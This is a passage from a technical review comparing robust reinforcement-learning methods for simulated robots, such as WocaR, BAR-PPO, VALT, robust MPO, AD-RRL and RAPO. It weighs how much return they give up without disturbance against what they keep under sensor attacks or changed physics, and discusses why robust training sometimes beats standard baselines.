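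WocaR's policy learns from a weighted sum of its critic's estimate and PPO's usual score. The critic resembles OA-PPO's, which assumes a fixed range of errors around each command. In WocaR the range depends on the policy network, so a smoother policy leaves the attacker fewer options. WocaR therefore adds a smoothness penalty, with weights meant to be largest in states where a bad action would be disastrous. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports that WocaR's published code omits those weights.

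The defences can produce visibly different gaits. Liang and colleagues found that a Walker trained with PA-ATLA, which is ATLA with the PA-AD attacker, hopped on one leg, while one trained with WocaR lowered its body. They suspect the hopping reflects overfitting to the attacker.

### The cost measured against PPO

Nakanishi and colleagues re-ran all three defences. Each cell gives the nominal return, then the lowest return under attack.

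| Task | PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA | WocaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,018 / 871 | 3,617 / 1,528 | 3,484 / 1,806 | 3,689 / 1,575 |
| Walker | 3,895 / 540 | 4,323 / 281 | 3,948 / 2,359 | 4,579 / 3,791 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,917 / −128 | 5,613 / 2,839 | 5,082 / 3,504 | 4,388 / 1,566 |
| Ant | 5,628 / −404 | 5,543 / 3,196 | 5,433 / 2,408 | 5,501 / −637 |

SA-PPO, ATLA and WocaR all had higher nominal returns than PPO on Hopper and Walker, and 2–3% lower returns on Ant. On HalfCheetah, nominal returns were lower than PPO's by 5% for SA-PPO, 14% for ATLA and 26% for WocaR. WocaR trained for only 2 million steps on HalfCheetah, compared with PPO's 5 million, which may explain much of the difference.

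Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, also re-ran SA-PPO and WocaR, with 17 policies per method. The two studies found similar losses in nominal return for SA-PPO.

| Task | SA-PPO, Nakanishi and colleagues | SA-PPO, Li and colleagues | WocaR, Nakanishi and colleagues | WocaR, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
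| Hopper | −20% | −14% | −22% | −18% |
| Walker | −11% | −5% | −18% | 9% |
| HalfCheetah | 5% | 5% | 26% | 6% |
| Ant | 2% | 0% | 2% | 24% |

Both studies report the median policy for each method, and their ± figures describe variation between episodes, not between training runs. A difference of a few percent could therefore be luck. The gain on Hopper is more believable because it appears in both studies and for both methods. It may come from fewer falls, since the median PPO policy's return varied by 638 points between episodes in one study and 879 in the other, while WocaR's varied by 35 and 9.

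Returns under attack differ far more between the two studies. WocaR's worst return on Walker was 3,791 in one study and 1,064 in the other, and on Ant it was −637 and 1,830, respectively.

### Why the strongest attacker makes a poor trainer

*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* notes that training under attack can reduce nominal return. Li and colleagues measured this loss with ARPO, a version of PPO that maximizes only its return under the strongest attack. ARPO's nominal return was lower than PPO's by 32% on Hopper, 55% on Walker, 72% on HalfCheetah and 68% on Ant.

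In theory, robustness need not reduce nominal return. If the attacker may use only false readings that leave the best action unchanged, the best nominal policy is also the best policy under attack. Li and colleagues therefore attribute the loss to training. Gradient training stops at any policy that no small change improves, and the strongest attacker creates more such policies because it lowers the return of fragile policies a lot and that of robust policies only a little. However, a walking robot's best torques presumably shift with every small change in joint angle, so the condition on the attacker can hold only approximately.

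As an invented example, suppose a slow shuffle earns 1,200 points without an attack and 1,000 under attack, while a fast, stable gait earns 4,000 and 3,000. The gaits in between earn 2,500 without an attack but only 200 under attack. Standard training can move from the shuffle through the in-between gaits to the fast one. ARPO stays with the shuffle because every small step away from it lowers the return under attack. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, about a third of the starting policies ended in this kind of trap.

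The proposed remedy, BARPO, changes what the attacker aims for. Its attacker picks the false reading that most alters the policy's action probabilities,

$$\nu(s)=\arg\max_{\hat s\in B_\epsilon(s)} D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big),$$

whether or not the change does much harm. The finished method, BAR-PPO, also mixes in PPO's ordinary objective. Li and colleagues tested that mixture with ARPO's attacker too. The table again gives nominal and lowest attacked returns, and the figures marked "about" follow from percentages in the paper.

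| Task | PPO | ARPO | ARPO with PPO's objective | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,699 / 1,130 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,206 / 2,496 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,997 / about 1,090 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | about 5,390 / 1,185 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

BAR-PPO's nominal cost is −20% on Hopper, −2% on Walker, 4% on HalfCheetah and 7% on Ant.

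Using the milder attacker without PPO's objective raised ARPO's nominal return by 75–156% and also raised its attacked return on every task. ARPO's low nominal returns were therefore not necessary for its robustness. But nominal return was still about 30% below PPO's on HalfCheetah and Ant. Adding PPO's objective to ARPO while keeping the strongest attacker brought nominal return on those two tasks within about 1% of PPO's. PPO's objective can therefore restore nominal return there without the milder attacker, which mainly adds robustness.

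Some trade-off between nominal and attacked return remains. On Walker, adding PPO's objective to the milder attacker raised nominal return from about 4,270 to 4,732 but lowered the worst attacked return from about 3,470 to 2,699.

### The cost measured against SAC

PPO is a weak baseline on HalfCheetah, and Nakanishi and colleagues also measured the loss in nominal return against SAC. Their method, VALT, needs no separate training for the attacker. The attacker gains whatever the robot loses, so the robot's critic, with its sign reversed, can rate false readings for the attacker. VALT-EPS mixes the worst reading found by gradient search with random ones. VALT-SOFT picks readings with a probability that rises smoothly with the damage they do, much as QARL's adversary picks its pushes.

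| Task | SAC | SAC with smoothness penalty | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,199 / 2,979 | 3,237 / 2,947 | 3,297 / 3,212 | 3,228 / 2,986 |
| Walker | 5,866 / 337 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 5,604 / 4,981 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,985 / −51 | 6,350 / 2,026 | 6,027 / 4,647 | 5,881 / 3,584 |
| Ant | 6,583 / −1,953 | 6,790 / 68 | 6,332 / 1,487 | 6,719 / 2,757 |

On Hopper, standard SAC was already robust, so there was little to gain. On Walker, the smoothness penalty raised the worst return under attack from 337 to 5,180 and lowered the nominal return by 0.4%. Nominal returns on Ant also changed little, ranging from a 4% drop to a 3% gain.

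HalfCheetah is the exception. VALT-EPS lost 45% of SAC's nominal return, VALT-SOFT 46% and the smoothness penalty alone 42%. Compared with PPO's 5,917, VALT-EPS would appear to have gained 2%. The small losses on HalfCheetah in the PPO studies therefore reflect PPO's lower nominal return more than the effect of robust training. VALT may have lost some of its return because it collected all its training data on this task with false readings, but the smoothness penalty lost almost as much with no attacker in training. The fastest gait probably depends on precise readings.

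Whether the sacrifice in nominal return is worthwhile depends on the sensor errors the robot will meet. Under uniform random errors of the same maximum size, SAC scored 6,411 on HalfCheetah and VALT-EPS scored 5,900, so VALT helps there only against errors more harmful than random ones. On Ant, random errors cut SAC's return to 996, while VALT-SOFT kept 6,552.

### The 2026 methods and the selection of agents

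The weight $\lambda$ on a smoothness penalty controls how much nominal return a policy gives up, and researchers usually pick it by trial and error. Andam and colleagues instead state the loss they will accept under attack and let $\lambda$ adjust. Their constraint is

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\text{wc}})\le\eta\,|J(\pi_k)|,$$

where $J$ is discounted return, $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ is the policy under the strongest attack, $\pi_k$ is the current policy and $\eta$ is the tolerated loss, such as 20%. Nobody can compute the left side exactly, so the method, RaC, substitutes an upper bound. It raises $\lambda$ when the bound exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise. RaC-SA uses the bound behind SA-PPO. RaC-Radial uses one that also accounts for how far an attack can make good actions less likely and bad ones more likely.

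RaC-SA doesn't reliably keep the loss of return under attack within the set tolerance. The reported Hopper policy lost 53% of its return with a tolerance of 20%, and the Walker policy lost 33% with a tolerance of 10%. These figures use undiscounted return, while the tolerance applies to discounted return, but Andam and colleagues acknowledge that their simplifications allow policies to exceed the tolerance.

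The other 2026 method, Advis, estimates the attacked return from ordinary training episodes. Andam and colleagues calculate how likely each recorded action would have been under attack, and weight the episode by

$$\rho=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the data. Episodes that an attack would make rarer then count for less. Over long episodes the weights become useless. If an attack makes every action just 1% less likely, the weight after 1,000 steps is 0.00004. Advis therefore works on short stretches of each episode and increases $\epsilon$ gradually during training.

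The two papers share their baseline policies, so they are not independent evidence. All methods trained for 2 million steps.

| Task | WocaR without smoothness penalty | SA-PPO | RaC-SA | RaC-Radial | Advis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,317 / 596 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 2,600 / 1,569 |
| Walker | 6,403 / 185 | 6,129 / 401 | 5,763 / 3,866 | 5,585 / 4,644 | 4,627 / 2,155 |
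| HalfCheetah | 5,666 / −89 | 4,903 / 3,796 | 4,983 / 4,802 | 5,903 / 3,728 | 4,781 / 4,111 |

Neither paper's main table includes plain PPO, so there is no proper baseline for measuring the loss in nominal return. WocaR without its smoothness penalty is a rough substitute, since its policies collapsed under attack on Walker and HalfCheetah much as PPO's do. Compared with it, RaC-Radial's nominal return was 21% lower on Hopper and 13% lower on Walker, but 4% higher on HalfCheetah. Advis's was 22%, 28% and 16% lower, respectively. On Hopper, where SA-PPO seemed not to reduce nominal return, Advis had a higher worst return under attack than SA-PPO (1,569 versus 1,129), but its nominal return was 955 points lower.

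The way Andam and colleagues chose the constrained policies would distort even a proper measurement of how much nominal return robust training loses. They tried many settings for each method, selected agents by nominal performance, dropped those that did badly against 40 RS attackers, and reported the remaining agent that did best under the full set of attacks. The first step discards the settings under which robust training lost the most nominal return, so the remaining agents would show how small the loss can be with careful tuning and would understate the typical loss. The last step may bias the estimate in the other direction, because the most robust of the remaining agents need not have the highest nominal return. A fair PPO baseline would need an equally wide search. The Advis study also began by discarding agents with poor nominal returns.

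The attacked returns in both papers come from unusually thorough tests, which used 2,328 trained attackers per policy, compared with 30 to 216 in earlier work. Andam and colleagues compared the strongest 5% of PA-AD attackers for each of six defences and found little overlap between the lists. Testing a defence with only a few attackers tuned on another can therefore make it look safer than it is. This error inflates the apparent benefit of robust training but does not change the measured loss of nominal return.

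### Whether the protection extends to changed physics

Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, trained SAC with an adversary that alters states slightly, then tested it on robots with scaled masses or friction. No changed robot appeared in training. The adversary is a linear function limited to shifts of length $e^{-5}\approx0.007$, and it acts inside the critic's target:

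$$r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(\cdot|s'+\delta)}\,Q(s'+\delta,\,a').$$

In ten runs per method, the adversarial policies kept high returns over a wider range of masses and friction than standard SAC on Hopper, Walker and Ant, but showed no improvement on HalfCheetah and Humanoid. The linear adversary gave more consistent gains than random noise or an attack that followed the critic's gradient.

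This is limited evidence that training against sensor errors also makes a policy robust to changes in physics. In a pure sensor attack, the policy would act on $s'+\delta$ but the critic would judge the action in the true state $s'$. Here the critic also receives $s'+\delta$, as though the robot had really landed there, so Stanton and colleagues describe their adversary as attacking both the observations and the dynamics. The result shows that training with small imagined shifts in state can prepare a policy for a heavier body, but it doesn't show that training with faulty sensors alone would do so.

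Stanton and colleagues show returns only as curves, and they report that the final nominal return fell slightly on some tasks. The size of this drop depends largely on the size of the shifts used in training. They suggest using the largest shift that causes no substantial drop in nominal return, and on HalfCheetah and Humanoid this rule yields a policy much like standard SAC's. The rule therefore keeps the drop small on every task, including those where the training adds no robustness.

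## Pessimism about the dynamics: worst-case value updates and learned models

Stanton and colleagues trained an adversary that changed only the next state the critic evaluated, not the simulated robot itself. Four other methods also keep the bad outcomes hypothetical, by building pessimism into the critic's targets or into a learned model of the robot. In contrast, RARL trains a second player to push the robot, and M2TD3 trains on the worst robots it can find. Three of the four papers report nominal performance close to or above that of standard training, but only one of them tabulates nominal returns on MuJoCo robots, and its standard baselines are weak.

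### The worst of three simulators

Maximum a posteriori Policy Optimization (MPO) is a learning algorithm that, like TD3, trains a critic to estimate future return. It samples 15 actions in each state and moves the policy towards those that the critic rates highest. Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, left this step alone and changed the critic's target. Their robot acts only in the nominal simulator. At each update, however, the algorithm also looks up where the same action would have led in simulators with altered bodies. With three simulators in the uncertainty set, the target is

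$$y=r+\gamma\min_{k=1,2,3}Q\big(s'_k,a'_k\big),$$

where $s'_k$ is the next state in simulator $k$ and $a'_k$ is the policy's action there. Soft-robust MPO uses the average of the three values instead of the minimum.

In an invented example, an action leads to a state worth 10 in the nominal simulator, 9 with a slightly longer leg and 5 with a much longer one. Standard MPO uses the nominal value, 10, soft-robust MPO uses the average, 8, and robust MPO uses the minimum, 5. Robust MPO therefore learns to avoid actions that would go badly on even one of the three bodies. The minimum can come from a different simulator at each step, so the target, like M3DDPG's, can be too pessimistic for any single body.

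Mankowitz and colleagues tested both versions on nine tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with five runs of 30,000 episodes each. They varied one body measurement per task, training on three values and testing on three others.

| Task | Measurement | Training values | Test values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole Swingup | Pole length (m) | 1.0, 1.4, 1.7 | 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 |
| Pendulum Swingup | Ball mass (kg) | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 |
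| Walker Run | Thigh length (m) | 0.225, 0.2375, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.375, 0.4 |
| Hopper Stand | Calf length (m) | 0.32, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.4, 0.475, 0.5 |
| Cheetah Run | Torso length (m) | 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.325, 0.35 |

Robust MPO had a higher return than standard MPO on the test bodies of all nine tasks. Soft-robust MPO beat standard MPO on every task except Cheetah, but it never beat robust MPO.

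The design favors the robust versions on most tasks, because the nominal body is the smallest in the training set and the test bodies are usually larger. When Mankowitz and colleagues used the middle or largest Cartpole value as the nominal one, all three methods performed about equally. On Pendulum, robust MPO kept a clear lead with the middle value as nominal. Cheetah's test torsos are shorter than any in training, so robust MPO's win there can't come from similar bodies in the training set.

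Extra data doesn't explain the gains either. Standard MPO did no better with three times as many episodes and sometimes did worse, which Mankowitz and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the nominal body. On Cartpole and Pendulum, DR with the same three simulators also did clearly worse than both robust versions. They argue that DR only adds variety to the data, while the robust updates prepare the policy for an adversary. But soft-robust MPO also beat DR, even though both average over the same simulators. Perhaps comparing three outcomes of the same action helps, since it should make the critic's targets less noisy.

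### From the nominal body outward

The main tests include no nominal returns. For Cartpole Balance and Pendulum Swingup, Mankowitz and colleagues also plotted return as pole length increased from its nominal value, from 0.5 to 1.9 metres on Cartpole and from 1.0 to 1.5 metres on Pendulum. At the nominal length, both robust versions were competitive with standard MPO. As the pole length moved further from nominal, robust MPO kept more of its return than standard MPO did. Soft-robust MPO also did better than standard MPO, but its return fell as the change in length grew.

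This is weak evidence that robust updates preserve nominal return in general. Cartpole and Pendulum each have a single motor, and one policy may be nearly optimal for every pole length tested. A running robot may have to give up a fast gait for a careful one, but the paper has no comparable curve for Walker, Hopper or Cheetah. The Cartpole curve also covers only pole lengths within the training range, which extends to 2.1 metres.

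Training on a wider range of dynamics can reduce the benefit of robust methods. On Cartpole, robust MPO did worse on poles of 2.0 to 2.3 metres when the longest training pole was 3.5 metres than when the longest was closer to that range, though it still did much better than standard MPO. Similarly, including extreme friction when training M2TD3 on HalfCheetah lowered its return at moderate friction.

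### Steering a learned model towards bad outcomes

Robust MPO needs simulators of the altered robots. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, do without them. Their method, AD-RRL, builds on PolyGRAD, which learns a diffusion model of the nominal robot's behavior and trains the policy on short trajectories from that model. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps until a plausible sequence of ten states and actions remains. AD-RRL shifts each of these steps towards a lower return:

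$$\tau_{i-1}\sim\mathcal{N}\big(\mu_i-c_i\Sigma_i g_i,\;\Sigma_i\big).$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the trajectory with $i$ steps of noise left, $\mu_i$ and $\Sigma_i$ are the mean and covariance of the ordinary denoising step, and $g_i$ is the gradient of a second network's return prediction. The gradient adjusts only the states. The actions still follow the policy, so the model makes transitions less favorable without changing how actions are chosen.

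The factor $c_i$ sets the degree of pessimism. Foffano and colleagues aim to maximize the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of trajectories, the same risk measure that Pinto and colleagues used to justify RARL's pushes. Under this objective, the adversary may make any trajectory at most $1/\alpha$ times as likely as before, which is ten times for $\alpha=0.1$. Foffano and colleagues choose $c_i$ to respect this limit, but in their proof they check it only at the centre of each shifted step, and samples further out can exceed it.

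They trained every method for 1.5 million steps, with five runs each. The nominal returns are listed below with standard errors. In Reacher, a two-joint arm has to touch a target, and returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Task | AD-RRL | PolyGRAD | PPO | DR on PPO | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,280 ± 14 | 3,347 ± 52 | 2,999 ± 432 | 2,316 ± 482 | 362 ± 14 |
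| HalfCheetah | 4,126 ± 247 | 3,879 ± 626 | 2,408 ± 546 | 2,429 ± 559 | 3,117 ± 55 |
| Walker | 4,358 ± 187 | 3,489 ± 457 | 1,894 ± 349 | 2,385 ± 589 | 2,948 ± 599 |
| Reacher | −4.0 ± 0.1 | −4.5 ± 0.1 | −5.2 ± 0.6 | −15.8 ± 1.4 | −21.3 ± 5.8 |
| InvertedPendulum | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 | 635 ± 192 |

PolyGRAD is the right baseline for measuring the effect of pessimism on nominal return, because it is AD-RRL without the push towards bad outcomes. AD-RRL's nominal return is 2% lower than PolyGRAD's on Hopper, 6% higher on HalfCheetah and 25% higher on Walker, but none of these differences reaches two standard errors. Its gain on Reacher is 2.8 standard errors. So the pessimism did no visible harm to nominal return, and it seems to have helped on Reacher.

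AD-RRL's much larger leads over PPO are less meaningful because other studies report PPO returns on Walker and HalfCheetah that are more than twice those in this comparison. They also report TD3 returns on HalfCheetah that are more than twice AD-RRL's.

The table also gives nominal returns for M2TD3, which Tanabe and colleagues did not report. Its return of 3,117 on HalfCheetah supports the large nominal loss inferred from their plots. Its return of 362 on Hopper may depend heavily on the uncertainty set, because in the 2022 study M2TD3 also did badly on Hopper when two masses varied along with friction, but not when friction varied alone. DR also shows one clear nominal loss, on Reacher, where it trained with motor strengths from 50 to 500.

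Foffano and colleagues then changed masses, friction, gravity and motor strength, depending on the robot. AD-RRL matched or beat the other methods in most of these tests. On Hopper, PolyGRAD had a slightly higher nominal return than AD-RRL but lost more return as the physics changed. AD-RRL's return fell sharply when the pendulum's cart became very heavy. Foffano and colleagues suspect that the model generates only difficult situations that are plausible for the nominal robot, so extreme physics rarely appears in training.

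In a further comparison, the model-free methods trained for 3 million steps, twice as many as AD-RRL. M2TD3 then matched AD-RRL's nominal return on Walker and outperformed it when Walker's physics changed. DR's policies on Walker and Hopper became less robust with longer training.

### A softer minimum over many simulators

Taking the lowest of three values ignores how likely each outcome is. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, use a softer minimum in their method, RAPO, which builds on PPO. The adversary may change the probabilities of the next states, but only within a budget $\epsilon$ on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The worst expected value within that budget is

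$$\max_{\eta\ge 0}\Big\{-\frac{1}{\eta}\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\eta V(s')}\big]-\frac{\epsilon}{\eta}\Big\},$$

where $V(s')$ is the value of the next state and $\eta$ controls how strongly the calculation favors bad outcomes. If the states worth 10, 9 and 5 are equally likely, a budget of 0.51 lets the adversary raise the probability of the worst to 82%. The target is then 5.8, between soft-robust MPO's 8 and robust MPO's 5. A small network learns to predict the best $\eta$ for each state and action.

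RAPO also decides which simulators to draw these next states from. It scores each simulator by the average value $h_k$ of the states it leads to and, if all were equally likely at first, samples it with probability

$$w_k=\frac{e^{-\beta h_k}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta h_j}},$$

with a second budget to limit $\beta$. Simulators on which the current policy does badly therefore appear more often, but the others don't disappear.

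Kim and Sreenath prove that the gap between a policy's nominal and worst-case value grows no faster than $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. This also limits the nominal cost of the best robust policy. Writing $R_\epsilon$ for the worst return within the budget and $C$ for the constant in their bound,

$$R_0(\pi_{\text{robust}})\ge R_\epsilon(\pi_{\text{robust}})\ge R_\epsilon(\pi^*)\ge R_0(\pi^*)-C\sqrt{\epsilon}.$$

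The bound is too loose to be useful in practice. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, a standard inequality gives a $C$ of about 7,000, while discounted returns can't exceed 100. The bound therefore allows a total loss of return unless $\epsilon$ is below about 0.0002.

The experiments scaled mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal, on Walker, Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper. Between 0.8 and 1.2, the range covered in training, RAPO's return on Walker stayed close to PPO's and was occasionally higher at the normal values. Outside that range, PPO's return collapsed and DR's declined more slowly, while RAPO's fell only modestly. RAPO also kept the most return on the other three robots, although the methods were closer on Ant. Kim and Sreenath present these returns only as curves. Their friction test is also uninformative about high friction,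 because return didn't change above the normal level.

They give numbers for a drone that carries a load on a flexible cable along a set path. The harder conditions had a heavier load, a longer cable and disturbances twice as strong.

| Method | Error in training conditions (cm) | Crashes in harder conditions | Error in harder conditions (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 | 40% | 18.2 |
| DR on PPO | 7.8 | 12% | 14.6 |
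| RARL | 8.4 | 25% | 15.2 |
| EPOpt | 9.1 | 16% | 13.9 |
| RAPO | 7.6 | 0% | 9.4 |

EPOpt, an earlier method, trains on the worst episodes from randomly drawn simulators. In training conditions, its error was 21% higher than PPO's, compared with 12% higher for RARL and 1% higher for RAPO. The errors exclude crashed flights, so they understate RAPO's advantage in harder conditions.

### Pessimistic planning after training

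Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add robustness without changing the training. They start from a policy trained with Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), a standard method that learns several models of the robot along with the policy and a value function. When the robot acts, a planner improves on the policy's choice at every step:

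1. Take the actions that the policy proposes and generate variations on them.
2. Simulate each variation in the learned model. After every predicted step, shift the predicted state, within a small radius, in the direction that lowers its estimated value.
3. Stop a simulation early if the learned models disagree too much about what happens next.
4. Favor the variations with the best pessimistic returns, repeat the search seven times, and act.

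The value function comes from standard training, so its estimates don't account for perturbations after the planned steps. A longer planning horizon makes the plan more pessimistic, though not necessarily closer to the true worst case. The horizon was 40 steps on Hopper and five on Reacher.

Herremans and colleagues changed torso mass and friction on Hopper, as Pinto and colleagues had when testing RARL, to avoid picking conditions that suited their own method. On Reacher they changed damping and motor strength. With five policies per task, the planner reduced the loss of return under every change, and also when two parameters changed together. Planning without the shifted states helped considerably on Reacher but often did nothing on Hopper. Without the early stop, the planner did worse than the policy alone on Reacher, presumably because it exploited errors in the model.

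The paper shows unperturbed returns only as points on these curves and does not quantify the loss in nominal return. That loss can be large, judging by how Herremans and colleagues set the radius. They increased it until nominal performance collapsed, tightened the early stop to restore performance, and repeated this until robustness stopped improving. They therefore tuned the method to keep nominal return good, and a user with less careful settings could lose much more.

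### Simulators, learned models and computing time

| Method | Altered simulators | Learned model of the robot | Main extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust MPO | Three in most experiments | No | Several simulator steps per update |
| AD-RRL | None | Diffusion model | Nearly four days of training |
| RAPO | 4 to 32 tested | No | Many simulator steps per update |
| Post-hoc planning | None | Several, from MBPO | Planning at every step of use |

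Robust MPO and RAPO need a simulator that can start from any recorded state, and their users must decide in advance which parameters might be wrong. On Ant, RAPO's normalized return rose from 0.50 with four simulators to 0.62 with 16, but 32 brought no further gain. AD-RRL and the planner need only the nominal robot and a limit on pessimism, but their learned models have not been trained on data from a robot with a different body.

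AD-RRL took 92 hours to train on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 62 for PolyGRAD and half an hour for PPO on a laptop. Once trained, its policy runs as fast as any other. The planner takes little training but runs slowly. On Hopper it took 0.09 to 0.15 seconds per step, depending on the processor, even when planning only 20 steps ahead. Hopper needs a new command every 0.008 seconds, so the planner was at least 11 times too slow for real-time control. On Reacher it took 0.014 to 0.024 seconds, roughly the 0.02 available. Switching the planner off restores the original policy and its full nominal return.

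## Why robust training sometimes wins with no perturbation

RARL beat TRPO on undisturbed HalfCheetah and Walker in 2017, the action-robust methods beat DDPG in 2019, and M2TD3 apparently beat TD3 on Ant in 2022. No policy can beat the nominal optimum, so the baseline must have fallen short of it in every real win. It is unclear whether robust training really makes up the shortfall and, if so, how. Five plausible explanations lead to different predictions.

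| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Disturbances widen exploration and free the robot from a poor gait | Random disturbances help about as much as an adversary's, but only if they act while the robot collects data |
| Robust training makes the policy smoother | A smoothness penalty gives the same gain with no disturbance |
| Some of the altered robots are easier to control | The gain appears only when the physics vary, and disappears without the easy robots |
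| The baseline was weak, badly tuned or unlucky | The gain shrinks with a better algorithm, equal tuning, longer training or more runs |
| The task has a maximum score | Robust and standard policies tie, and any loss stays hidden |

### Wider exploration

Standard training improves a gait in small steps, so it can settle on a poor one. A disturbance pushes the robot into states it would not otherwise reach, and some of those may lead to a better gait.

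Tessler and colleagues come closest to isolating this effect. When they removed the adversary's interference during data collection, PR-MDP lost its advantage over DDPG. The DDPG baseline already explored by randomly changing the policy network's parameters, the scheme that worked best for it. They conclude that PR-MDP needs both the interference and the robust updates, but they removed only the interference. Interference with ordinary updates might have worked just as well.

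Comparisons of random and learned disturbances also support exploration as an explanation. In the 2025 study by Nie and colleagues, adding random noise to TD3's commands produced about 60% of the nominal gain that their robust method, OA-TD3, achieved on HalfCheetah. In Lee and Lee's experiments, random pushes during training improved DDPG's performance on the undisturbed double pendulum. But exploration can't easily explain the rest of OA-TD3's gain if its attacks, like OA-PPO's, exist only in the critic's calculations and never move the robot.

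Noise can also act on the policy network instead of the robot. Kamalaruban and colleagues argue that gradient training succeeds only if it starts close enough to the solution in every direction that contains a trap. If there are ten such directions and a random start is safe in each with probability one half, only about one start in 1,000 avoids all the traps. Random noise in the updates lets training escape them. Where there are no traps, the researchers expect noisy updates to do slightly worse than ordinary ones, so any gain should disappear on tasks that standard training already solves reliably. Their tests measure return under changed mass and friction, so they don't show whether this prediction holds for nominal return.

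If mild disturbance helps and strong disturbance hurts, return should rise and then fall as the strength increases from zero. PR-MDP shows this pattern on Hopper, with the best results at 10–15% adversary control. Gu and colleagues found no such rise for PPO on Ant when they altered the robot's commands every 50 steps. Return fell with each increase in strength, from 0 to 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The disturbance apparently stayed on while they measured return, though, so they could have missed a small gain in nominal return.

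Stronger adversaries can also hinder learning. Tessler and colleagues got worse results when they gave the adversary more updates than the policy, and Li and colleagues found in 2025 that the strongest sensor attacks kept PPO policies stuck in poor gaits. Exploration is a well-supported explanation for gains over DDPG and a plausible one for some gains over TD3, but only at moderate adversary strengths.

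### Smoother policies

A robot's dynamics mostly vary smoothly with its state, so a good controller's actions usually should too. A penalty on abrupt changes in action, like the one in SA-PPO, therefore steers training away from many bad policies, even when nothing disturbs the robot.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, tested such a penalty on its own. For TRPO, whose policy draws each command from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the penalty is

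$$\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_{\|\tilde s-s\|\le\epsilon}\frac{\|\mu(s)-\mu(\tilde s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\Big].$$

A short gradient search finds the nearby state $\tilde s$ that changes the command most, but the robot trains on the ordinary task with correct sensor readings.

Over ten runs per method, the smoothness penalty raised TRPO's mean return on Swimmer, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. On Swimmer and HalfCheetah, the mean rose because the worst runs improved, while the best runs hardly changed. The penalty can therefore prevent failed training runs without producing a better gait than the best one from standard training.

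The TRPO test doesn't fully separate smoothing from exploration. Because the penalty divides by $\sigma^2$ and the policy learns $\sigma$, training can also reduce the penalty by raising $\sigma$, which makes the commands more random. Shen and colleagues' DDPG results avoid this problem because DDPG's policy has no $\sigma$. The penalty also improved return in those results, at every rank from the worst run to the best.

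All these runs lasted only 500,000 steps, a quarter of the shortest training in the M2TD3 study. The penalty may have sped up learning without improving the final policy, and longer runs would be needed to tell.

Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, provide a newer test with 20 runs per condition. Their penalty, L2C2-v2, compares the policy's commands in the current state $s$ and in a nearby state

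$$\tilde s=s+\varepsilon\odot(s'-s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state, each component of $\varepsilon$ is a random number between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies component by component. The policy therefore has to act consistently only over the distance that the robot covers in one step, and can still behave quite differently elsewhere. The penalty also gives extra weight to the least smooth states in each batch of data.

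Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested a smoothness penalty with two learning algorithms on the double pendulum, Hopper and a 15-segment Swimmer. Movements became smoother in all six combinations, and return rose in five. An older version of the penalty barely smoothed the policies and brought almost no benefit, as one would expect if smoothness causes the gain. But the tests included slight sensor noise, so part of the gain may come from resistance to noise rather than better nominal performance. They also increased Hopper's penalty for effort, which may favor gentler movements.

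On Ant, by contrast, increasing the penalty's weight made SAC's movements smoother but reduced its return. Kobayashi and Yamanaka attribute the loss to the task, which rewards speed. In re-runs by Nakanishi and colleagues, a smoothness penalty clearly raised nominal return on Hopper for PPO but not for SAC, and on HalfCheetah it reduced SAC's return far more than PPO's. Smoothing can therefore explain gains where the baseline often falls or fails to learn, but it can substantially reduce return on fast runners with a strong baseline.

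### Randomness as part of the objective

If random actions helped simply by widening exploration, rewarding the policy for acting randomly might be expected to raise nominal return. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, found the opposite. They trained SAC, which maximizes

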